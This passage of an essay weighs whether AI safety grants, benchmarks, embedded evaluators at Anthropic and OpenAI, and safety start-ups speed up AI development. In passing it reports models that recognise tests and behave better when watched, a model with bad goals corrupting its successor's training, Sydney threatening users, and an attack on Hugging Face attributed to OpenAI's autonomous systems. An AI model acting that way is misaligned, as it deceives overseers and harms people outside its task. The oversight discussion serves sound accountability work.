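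Christiano's "wild" guess was that his work on human feedback and early language models put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top 10. He thought he had made progress a few tenths of a per cent faster in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days). He also thought that others would have developed the method eventually, and that simpler training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well.

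Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. ChatGPT had appeared two months earlier, and Habryka thought human feedback was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He argued that nobody else seemed about to do the same thing, because the only other lab with a similar training system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

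Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. But Habryka was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, a much broader category than Christiano had in mind. On that definition, the figure meant ChatGPT had raised investment by 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano could accept. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go to the most ambitious AI research and thought there was some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft.

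They disagreed more about the method itself. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback, which implies a speedup of at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought the public had reacted to a free and simple chat window, and to several years of progress that most people hadn't noticed. He thought OpenAI could have had much the same success by training the model on good conversations instead.

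A few weeks later Microsoft released a chatbot that called itself Sydney and became notorious for threatening users. Habryka thought that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, and took its failure as evidence that human feedback had made the earlier chatbot usable as a product. The comparison would be strong evidence only if the two chatbots were otherwise alike, and Sydney could also search the web, which gave users another way to provoke it. Habryka was also relying on an outsider's guess about how Sydney was trained.

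By the end of 2023 the leading labs were using human feedback in their main models. This shows that the method was useful, but not how long the labs would have taken to adopt it without Christiano and his colleagues. One can estimate the speed-up from a method by multiplying the delay before someone else would have developed it by how much it speeds up progress. If others would have needed another year, and the method makes the field 2 per cent faster, the speed-up is about a week. To reach Habryka's figure, the delay would have to be much longer or the effect much larger.

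Another participant thought human feedback was the wrong target and saw more harm in safety-minded people helping to train large language models at all, which is closer to Richard Ngo's later criticism of OpenAI. The procedure treats this as a question about talent, and Greenblatt's guess of six months to three years suggests that talent could matter far more than any single method.

### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

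A benchmark can direct safety researchers towards capability work without their noticing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this might happen. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, which combined its results on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics and common sense. Then they checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety benchmarks.

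They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are exactly opposite. A higher safety score always means a safer result.

| Safety benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
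| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to get round safeguards | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability. The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so TruthfulQA resembled them at least as much as they resembled each other. A company can raise its score on a benchmark like this just by training a larger model. If a lab rewards its safety team for the score, or a funder pays for improvements in it, some of the effort will probably go into making models more capable.

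The results also depend on how researchers calculate a score. Calibration, for example, is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When Ren and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, which also rewards correct answers, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, but the correlation was 0.20 when they used a formula that isolates calibration.

A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability is a warning about incentives, but it only describes how scores vary between models. It doesn't tell a funder how much one project would speed up AI. For example, somebody could improve a model's TruthfulQA score with a trick that helps nothing else. Ren and colleagues also point out that a benchmark can be unrelated to capability and still be useless for safety. Even a method that scores well on this correlation test, such as one that stops a model from giving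 dangerous advice, may speed up AI by letting a company release the model sooner.

Later work has supported the warning, with exceptions. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability tests than with one another, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with ability was strongly negative. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, or refuses too many harmless ones, measured something distinct from general ability. BBQ, a popular bias test, behaved more like a reasoning test when the researchers scored it by accuracy, and that score is often the only bias result companies publish for a new model.

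*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Scores from one scoring method had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test, while scores from another had a correlation of 0.16. On the benchmark's headline score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models. The paper also found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks in a sample of seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared in a sample of 18. Grantmakers who use such figures should be suspicious of small samples.

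Scores on some safety tests don't seem to track general ability. For example, *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites this finding for honesty as measured by the MASK benchmark.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a set limit, and would check each grant. This would be better than trusting the word "safety" in an application. But the rule would be easy to satisfy by choosing a convenient benchmark or scoring formula, and many valuable projects have no benchmark at all. The correlation is therefore more useful as one piece of evidence about a grant than as a condition for funding.

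### FrontierMath and Mechanize

Safety funders also pay for benchmarks meant to inform the public, and labs can use those too. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's role in funding it became public only when the company announced a record score for its o3 model.

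According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was preparing to hold back. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. Epoch was free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know.

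Much of the safety community belongs to effective altruism, a charitable movement. In *bruce's shortform*, the forum user bruce saw a pattern in what OpenAI had got from the movement: "first funding, then talent, then PR, and now this."

A lab that owns the problems and solutions can test every change to a model on hard mathematics without asking anyone. This can speed up research even if the lab never trains a model on the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* confirms that Epoch had no part in OpenAI's own tests of o3. But OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself, so the speed-up is probably just the time it saved by using a group that already knew how to organise them. Epoch's reputation was harder to replace, and it made a record score more impressive.

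The benchmark also let outsiders follow AI's progress, as its makers intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported earlier in 2026 that the model had solved 38 per cent of the hardest group of problems at least once in ten tries. People preparing for powerful AI need such results. Epoch could have provided them without giving one company the solutions, but it would have needed other funding.

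The safety community was already a large donor to Epoch AI. The gifts from Coefficient Giving listed on Epoch AI's *Support us* page add up to about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $70,000 to improve FrontierMath.

In April 2025 three former Epoch staff members, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize. The start-up builds simulated workplaces in which AI companies can train and test their agents, and its stated aim is to automate all work. Before that month Coefficient Giving had given Epoch about $13.3 million. Some of that money had helped Mechanize's founders build their knowledge of AI and their reputations.

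Epoch's donors shouldn't count everything Mechanize does as a downside of their grants. The founders might have started a similar company without ever working at Epoch, and AI labs can buy such training environments elsewhere or build their own. But a funder who looked only at Epoch's publications would miss this downside entirely, because the effects of training people can appear years after a grant, at an organisation the funder has never supported.

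### Whether small speed-ups matter now

Many people in the safety community now think they can hardly speed up AI. The amounts of money involved support this view. Investors had put $141 billion into Anthropic before it listed, and $30 million is about 0.02 per cent of that. Christiano argued more generally in 2023 that safety researchers have little effect on the field's speed because they are a small part of it, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each extra researcher in a crowded field adds less than the one before.

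This seems right for an ordinary grant to a safety charity or a university group, but it is less convincing for very large gifts and for new labs. If 1 per cent of the Anthropic shares that people have committed to charity went into one start-up, that start-up would receive $1.4 billion. A method that every company copies can also have an effect out of proportion to its cost, because the whole field's spending multiplies the effect.

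People disagree about whether a speed-up of only a few weeks matters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development leaves researchers less time with AI systems at each level of ability, so they will have made less progress on safety by the time AI reaches a dangerous level. Competition makes this worse by drawing people and computing power away from safety research.

In reply to a similar worry, Christiano argued that people were doing very little to reduce AI risk in 2018, so losing a week of that work did little harm. He expects most useful safety work to happen once researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. He also thinks holding back progress creates an overhang, in which people underestimate what AI can do, spend too little on it for a while, and then catch up suddenly when they notice.

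The disagreement depends on what makes safety research more productive over time. Suppose safety researchers make one unit of progress a month in the early years and ten units a month shortly before dangerous AI arrives, and an early speed-up brings AI development forward by a month. If better AI models are what make the later months so productive, those months still happen, only sooner, and the world loses one early month, or one unit of progress. But if the field becomes productive because people slowly gain experience, build institutions and pass laws, it will have had one month less to develop when dangerous AI arrives, and the world loses a late month, or ten units.

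Both explanations are probably partly true. Researchers couldn't study deception in ChatGPT before it existed, but better models won't make a parliament pass a law ten times faster. A funder who thinks the main obstacles are technical should therefore worry less about an early speed-up than one who thinks governments need time.

AI's growing role in research makes time more valuable. The evaluation group METR says Anthropic's models now improve on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, so researchers get roughly half as long with each generation. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), AI may speed up safety research less than capability research, because progress in safety is harder to measure. Anthropic has decided that gaining at least six weeks is worth delaying the training of its next model. A few weeks may matter more now than they seemed to in 2018, though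 few outsiders can still do anything to gain or lose them.

The 2017 grant passes the test fairly easily if we count only the money. In the earlier example, a 6 per cent chance of influence justified a speed-up of up to 18 days, and the main estimate for the money is 2.3 days. Adding Greenblatt's higher figure for recruits raises the total to about 24 days, and the grant fails. So the number of people who joined because of the endorsement matters more than OpenAI's budget, although the budget is easiest to argue about because the accounts are public.

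### What an organisation could record

Funders could collect much of this evidence at the time, when it is cheap. In 2017 Open Philanthropy could have written something like this:

| Question | Possible entry for the OpenAI grant |
|---|---|
| What share of the lab's spending will this cover? | About a third in the first year |
| Who else would pay, and how soon? | Founders have pledged up to $1 billion; record how much has arrived |
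| Who will join because of our approval? | Ask new recruits each year whether the grant affected their decision |
| How much will this speed up AI? | From money, about 2 days, with a range from zero to two months; from recruits, unknown |
| What would change the estimate? | A product that prompts rivals to spend more; a change to a profit-making company |
| When will we check? | Before each yearly payment |

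The question about recruits would have been the most valuable. OpenAI was small enough that someone could have asked every new employee, and the answers would have replaced the invented 2 per cent with a figure based on evidence.

Research groups need a slightly different record. *Misalignment or misuse? (2025)* recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether the method would help people misuse AI. That assessment could also cover acceleration by estimating how much the method improves a commercial product and how soon others would have found it. A group that builds a benchmark could publish the benchmark's correlation with general ability, who paid for it, who can see the answers, and where the group's former staff go to work.

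Epoch has adopted part of this. It lists gifts of $70,000 or more with their dates, and after the FrontierMath dispute it promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. To keep such a promise, an organisation has to refuse contracts that let a company decide when the public learns of its role.

In their forum exchange, Tallinn's critic suggested that he publish his specific concerns about a start-up before investing in it. Engineers considering a job there would then know what to look out for, and the founders would have to answer for the concerns later. Publishing them would also reduce how much the prestige of his investment speeds up AI, because an investment that comes with a public list of concerns is a weaker endorsement. Some founders would refuse the money on those terms, but if Tallinn is right that they can easily get it elsewhere, going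 without his investment wouldn't slow them down.

Publishing a detailed account of why a method would speed up AI also advertises the method, so a group may need to keep some estimates private and show them only to its funders. Organisations will also be tempted to give low estimates, especially if funders reward them. A funder could pay a critic to make a separate estimate and publish the two side by side. If Christiano and Habryka had made such estimates in 2017, they might have discovered before ChatGPT, rather than after it, that they disagreed about whether human feedback would turn a language model into a product.

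## Evaluators who work inside the labs

A lab keeps the best records of how fast its models are improving and how they misbehave. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the lab, with access to its internal systems and staff, and reports to people outside it. Embedded evaluators give the safety community some of what Open Philanthropy wanted from a seat on OpenAI's board, without requiring the community to fund the lab's research. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit such evaluators in the autumn of 2026, on quite different terms.

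### Testing a model before it is finished

Outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A company may use a new model internally long before selling it, and a model with bad goals could do serious damage in that time, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the people and procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it and what staff do after a warning. An outsider can't learn this by questioning the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it normally would.

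Apollo's main example is an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI's autonomous systems carried it out, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo says the problem arose too early in development for tests of the finished model to catch it.

This is a good argument against relying on final tests, but weaker evidence that embedded evaluators would have prevented the attack. They would have had to examine the right training run at the right time. Outsiders can also test a model early without working inside the lab, and OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. Working inside mainly gives evaluators access to surrounding evidence, such as training records and conversations with staff. Apollo also had an interest in the conclusion, since it was preparing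 to become an embedded evaluator.

The evaluation group METR will soon work inside OpenAI, on terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. METR's staff can search the records of what the model did in training and in tests, and compare them with OpenAI's monitoring records. They can also try to provoke bad behaviour in checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages, and can design new experiments based on what their searches find. They hope to find failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

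### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access as part of wider pledges about the pace of AI development. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Its other evaluators, including the consulting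 firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements in detail.

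| Evaluator and lab | Task | Access and length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks from the company's models and practices | Six people with employee-like access; ongoing | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Check whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |
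| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and records from that run | Independent, subject to OpenAI's rules on redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests | One report; nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
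| Goodfire at OpenAI | Find and fix faults in training | Models' internal workings | Some findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allow the company to request redactions of confidential information and delays to publication. They also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which usually stop people from moving straight between assessing a company and working for it.

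Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and supplies equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments at any company but accepts free use of the companies' models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx thought interviews mattered because employees can point out what outsiders have missed. None of the four can read OpenAI staff's messages on Slack.

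Apollo can talk freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list. Its staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Requiring confirmation is a reasonable protection against gossip, and a tip can still show an evaluator where to look. The rule about unlisted employees is more worrying. Most of what OpenAI's board knew before it dismissed Altman in 2023 came from executives who spoke to it privately. An employee in a similar position today couldn't have such a conversation with Apollo without the company finding out.

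OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners and valuable questions when nobody was forcing it to, but says it hasn't kept Altman's promise. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September. OpenAI cited the Accord rather than Altman's stronger pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign of retreat.

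The pilots could still lead to better terms. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. If that assessment includes internal messages and unrestricted conversations with staff, the pilots will look like a sensible first step.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews.

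METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR mainly used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4, or about 17 months of progress at the earlier pace in one year. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

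METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. It was more confident that growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not hold for messier work.

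The evaluators had generous access, but these results don't yet test what Amodei promised. Anthropic announced the employee-like access only two weeks before the work ended. According to Lorica, METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more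 informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording accurately described the company's best guess but left out its uncertainty. That uncertainty mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nobody with only the public report could have made this comparison.

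Before METR received employee-like access, it had criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence from after the model's release supported that conclusion. METR also used a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and passages that Anthropic had removed from another public report.

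An evaluator can find errors by reading private documents and asking questions. In November, METR could also make its own measurement from Anthropic's data, rather than only judge whether the company's argument held together. That is a substantial gain, but it also made the published findings depend more on evidence readers can't see.

### Redactions and the right to describe them

A redaction right is a lab's contractual power to remove material from an outside evaluator's report. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether any finding depended heavily on it. It disclosed both at the top of the report,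 and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help rivals, and a funder worried about acceleration should want some of it kept private. But a company could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing. The main protection is that METR saw the originals and described the gaps itself.

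METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another group with the same data might have arrived at a different figure, so readers must trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes, but outsiders can't repeat an analysis without its data.

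The terms were weaker earlier in the year, when the companies taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the labs had shaped the exercise. If a company withholds approval and nobody mentions it, readers don't know that anything is missing.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a lab has a serious safety problem, and that embedded evaluators would find 80 per cent of such problems and never raise a false alarm. If the evaluators can publish everything, a report that mentions no problem should lower the reader's estimate to about 17 per cent. If their contract stops them from reporting half of the problems they find, the same report should lower it only to about 38 per cent. The lab can advertise an independent assessment in either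 case.

The ban on publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models could have this effect on Transluce's report. Transluce will test at least one such model, and Apollo argued for embedding partly on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise from internal use.

Evaluators can repair some of the damage if they are allowed to describe the restrictions they work under. In the example, they could add a warning whenever a restriction hid an important problem. A report that mentioned no problem and carried no warning would then bring the estimate back down to 17 per cent. A warning would be harder to interpret, since labs also redact harmless trade secrets.

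Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to its agreement. It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and list questions it couldn't assess. Transluce will report which access it requested and whether OpenAI approved it. These rights also encourage the lab to be generous, because refusing a sensible request will look bad in the final report.

### Who can act on a finding

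Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison holds for where they work and what they can see, but bank supervisors also have legal authority. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the writer SE Gyges objects that a bank can't opt out of this oversight, while Anthropic could ask METR to leave. Gyges would have preferred a contract that gave a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

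He is right that METR lacks authority, since it can't stop a training run or a release at Anthropic or any other lab. Anthropic can end the arrangement, and OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for further access. The White House Accord adds some public pressure to continue, but it is voluntary.

An evaluator therefore has to influence people who have power. At Anthropic these are the executives and directors. At OpenAI they include the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which became independent in 2024 with a mandate to oversee critical safety measures, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings and can take disputes about access directly to the committee. Paul Christiano now sits on that committee. An evaluator can thus give a voting director needed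 information, even though it has no vote itself.

This could correct the worst weakness of the old board seat, which was that its holder had no independent way to check what managers reported. A director today could read a full account by people who had examined the models. But the committee must still persuade the rest of the board.

Evaluators can also influence a lab by publishing their findings. Directors work in confidence, so outsiders still can't judge what Holden Karnofsky achieved at OpenAI, but METR's objections to Anthropic's August report became public within three months. An evaluator is more likely than a director to learn of a problem in time, but has less power to influence the lab's decision.

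Some early signs suggest that publication affects what labs write. In May METR expected Anthropic to revise its risk report after the review. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

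The timing suggests that METR may have had some effect, but Anthropic had its own data and a legal duty to inform investors, so it might have said the same thing anyway. Changing a document is also easier than changing a plan. A funder should give METR some credit for better informing the public, but much less for any particular decision until someone involved explains how it was made.

### METR's ties and its size

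Gyges's most serious objection concerns independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges argues that such ties would probably disqualify METR under the standards for financial auditors.

Gyges also traces METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, which funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Coefficient's main funders invested in Anthropic, and its former head, Karnofsky, works there. Gyges thinks METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

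These links are within the same small circle of people that made it hard to judge the 2017 grant. People who expect to meet a lab's staff socially, or to work with them later, have a reason to judge the lab gently, and may not notice that they have one. The links don't prove that METR softens its findings.

By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially. METR refuses Anthropic's cash but accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. Gyges thinks METR's tokens are worth millions of dollars. METR may not depend heavily on them, since it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It could presumably buy some tokens if Anthropic stopped supplying them. But METR can get access to Anthropic's internal data only from Anthropic, which gives the company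 more leverage than free tokens do.

The reports METR has published since Gyges wrote in September are some evidence against the charge. An evaluator eager to please could have accepted Anthropic's wording about a factor of two, but METR challenged it just as the company was preparing to list its shares. Yet in both May and November, METR disputed Anthropic's reasoning and then agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, which a critic could see as a pattern of harmless criticism. Neither set of models caused a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence that METR was right, because a moderate risk would usually have led to the same result.

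A better test will come when an evaluator thinks a lab should stop something profitable. Funders could prepare for it by paying a second group, with different friends and donors, to examine the same private evidence. If the two groups agreed, their social ties would matter less.

Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Two and a half full-time staff can't follow everything a company that size does. They can investigate a few questions well, as METR did with the pace of research, but their silence on other subjects isn't reassuring.

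Hiring more evaluators wouldn't solve everything. Someone at METR argued in an earlier forum discussion that the labs' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise. The OpenAI agreements fit this view. Apollo is sending six people, and sending more wouldn't let them talk freely to employees who aren't on the list. At Anthropic, where access is wider, the number of evaluators is probably the tighter limit.

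### Leaving, and saying why

Embedded evaluation is easier to reverse than an investment. METR and Transluce would lose no fees by leaving, and the pilots at OpenAI end after a few weeks or months unless both sides agree to continue. The published findings remain useful afterwards. If an arrangement turns out badly, it will have used up some evaluators' time and may have led the public to trust the lab too much, but it won't have created a new lab that keeps growing.

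Short contracts have a drawback, though. Transluce will write its first report while it hopes to negotiate broader access for 2027 and the details of the next assessment aren't final, so it has a reason to avoid offending OpenAI just when its candour matters most. OpenAI also has a reason to treat Transluce well, since losing a respected evaluator after six weeks would be embarrassing. The pressure on the two organisations is more equal if other evaluators would refuse the same terms.

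An evaluator's threat to leave puts pressure on a lab only if the public would learn of the departure. METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report included a "silent exit option". Silence may have helped to persuade companies to take part in an experiment, but the public learns nothing from an unannounced exit. The newer rights to explain redactions and refused requests are better, though they mainly concern what evaluators write in a finished report. A funder could also ask for a clause that lets an evaluator leave at any time and publish a short reason that the lab can't redact. A reason such as "OpenAI refused access that we needed" would reveal no technical secrets and do very little harm to an honest lab.

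Evaluators can pull their staff out of a lab more easily than they can take back their approval. A lab can mention its embedded evaluators in every interview, and few readers will check how much the evaluators were allowed to see. METR has worried about this kind of safety-washing. An earlier post, mentioned in the same forum discussion, was meant to correct the belief that METR had official oversight of all the labs and would tell everyone about anything really concerning. Evaluators can reduce the problem by stating their limits at the top of a report, as METR did in November, and by objecting when a company exaggerates their role. Gyges complained that METR hadn't corrected Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors.

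### Whether evaluators speed up AI

An evaluator who finds a fault helps the developer fix it. Sometimes the fix only makes the model safer, but it can also make the model more useful or save a failed training run. The risk of improving capabilities is greatest with Goodfire, whose main task at OpenAI includes debugging training runs and whose findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work, but he was still happy for OpenAI to get more help understanding how its models work inside.

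If Goodfire made OpenAI's research 1 per cent more productive for a year, and a fifth of the field's progress depended on OpenAI, it would bring AI forward by about 18 hours. OpenAI could hire similar experts itself, so Goodfire's actual effect would be smaller. But if Goodfire developed a debugging method that every lab copied, the speed-up could be several days. Funders of such work should therefore ask who will see the method as well as the results.

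METR and Apollo are less likely to improve a lab's research by accident, because they mostly assess risks and don't build training tools. Their reports can still help the lab's competitors. METR's estimate that AI is responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration is a reason for other companies to spend more on AI-assisted research. Most leading labs were already pursuing this, so they probably learned little from the general finding, though they might have learned much more from the redacted details.

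Evaluators can also leak secrets without meaning to. In 2026, METR reported that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models, and that attackers had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators become a more attractive target as they gain access to more labs, and a stolen training method could speed up a rival far more than anything in a public report. Working on the lab's own equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, reduces this risk.

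Evaluators could also slow AI down. NPR reports that METR's November assessment raised concern about how close companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI without human help, and some people have called for new rules against it. If governments or labs act on that concern, the assessment could delay AI by far more than 18 hours.

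## Start-ups that sell AI safety

Two of the four groups that OpenAI has agreed to admit, Apollo and Goodfire, are companies whose investors hope to make a profit. Such a company looks like a safer bet than a frontier lab because it is small and its founders want to make AI safer. But it has to sell something, and customers may pay more for better AI than for safer AI.

### Products, customers and the choice of a company

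Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues for these companies in a personal post, *The case for AGI safety products* (2026). Most of the examples in this table come from that post.

| Product | What the customer gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tools | A view of what happens inside a model, and ways to change it | Goodfire |
| Monitoring | Warnings when an AI agent misbehaves | Apollo |
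| Red-teaming | Deliberate attacks that expose a model's weaknesses | Gray Swan |
| Evaluations | Tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking | Irregular |
| Insurance | Safety standards, and cover if an AI system causes losses | AI Underwriting Company |

Frontier labs buy some of these products. Other customers use AI without building it, such as a bank whose programmers work with coding agents. There are only a few frontier labs, so a safety company that wants to grow usually also needs customers that only use AI.

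Founders choose a company over a charity partly to raise capital. Hobbhahn expected that a safety organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing power for automated research in 2026 or 2027. The higher figure is about two-thirds of what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave in 2025. Hobbhahn also thinks venture capital firms decide faster than charitable funders. A company can also offer better pay. Conjecture, a London start-up, promised salaries competitive with the largest technology firms when it launched in 2022.

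Paying customers also test whether a product is useful. They will complain within a week if it isn't, whereas a researcher can work for years on a method that nobody needs. Hobbhahn compares AI safety to solar power, which needed scientists first and manufacturers later. But he would leave theory and most policy research, which have no obvious buyers, to charities and governments.

### Goodfire

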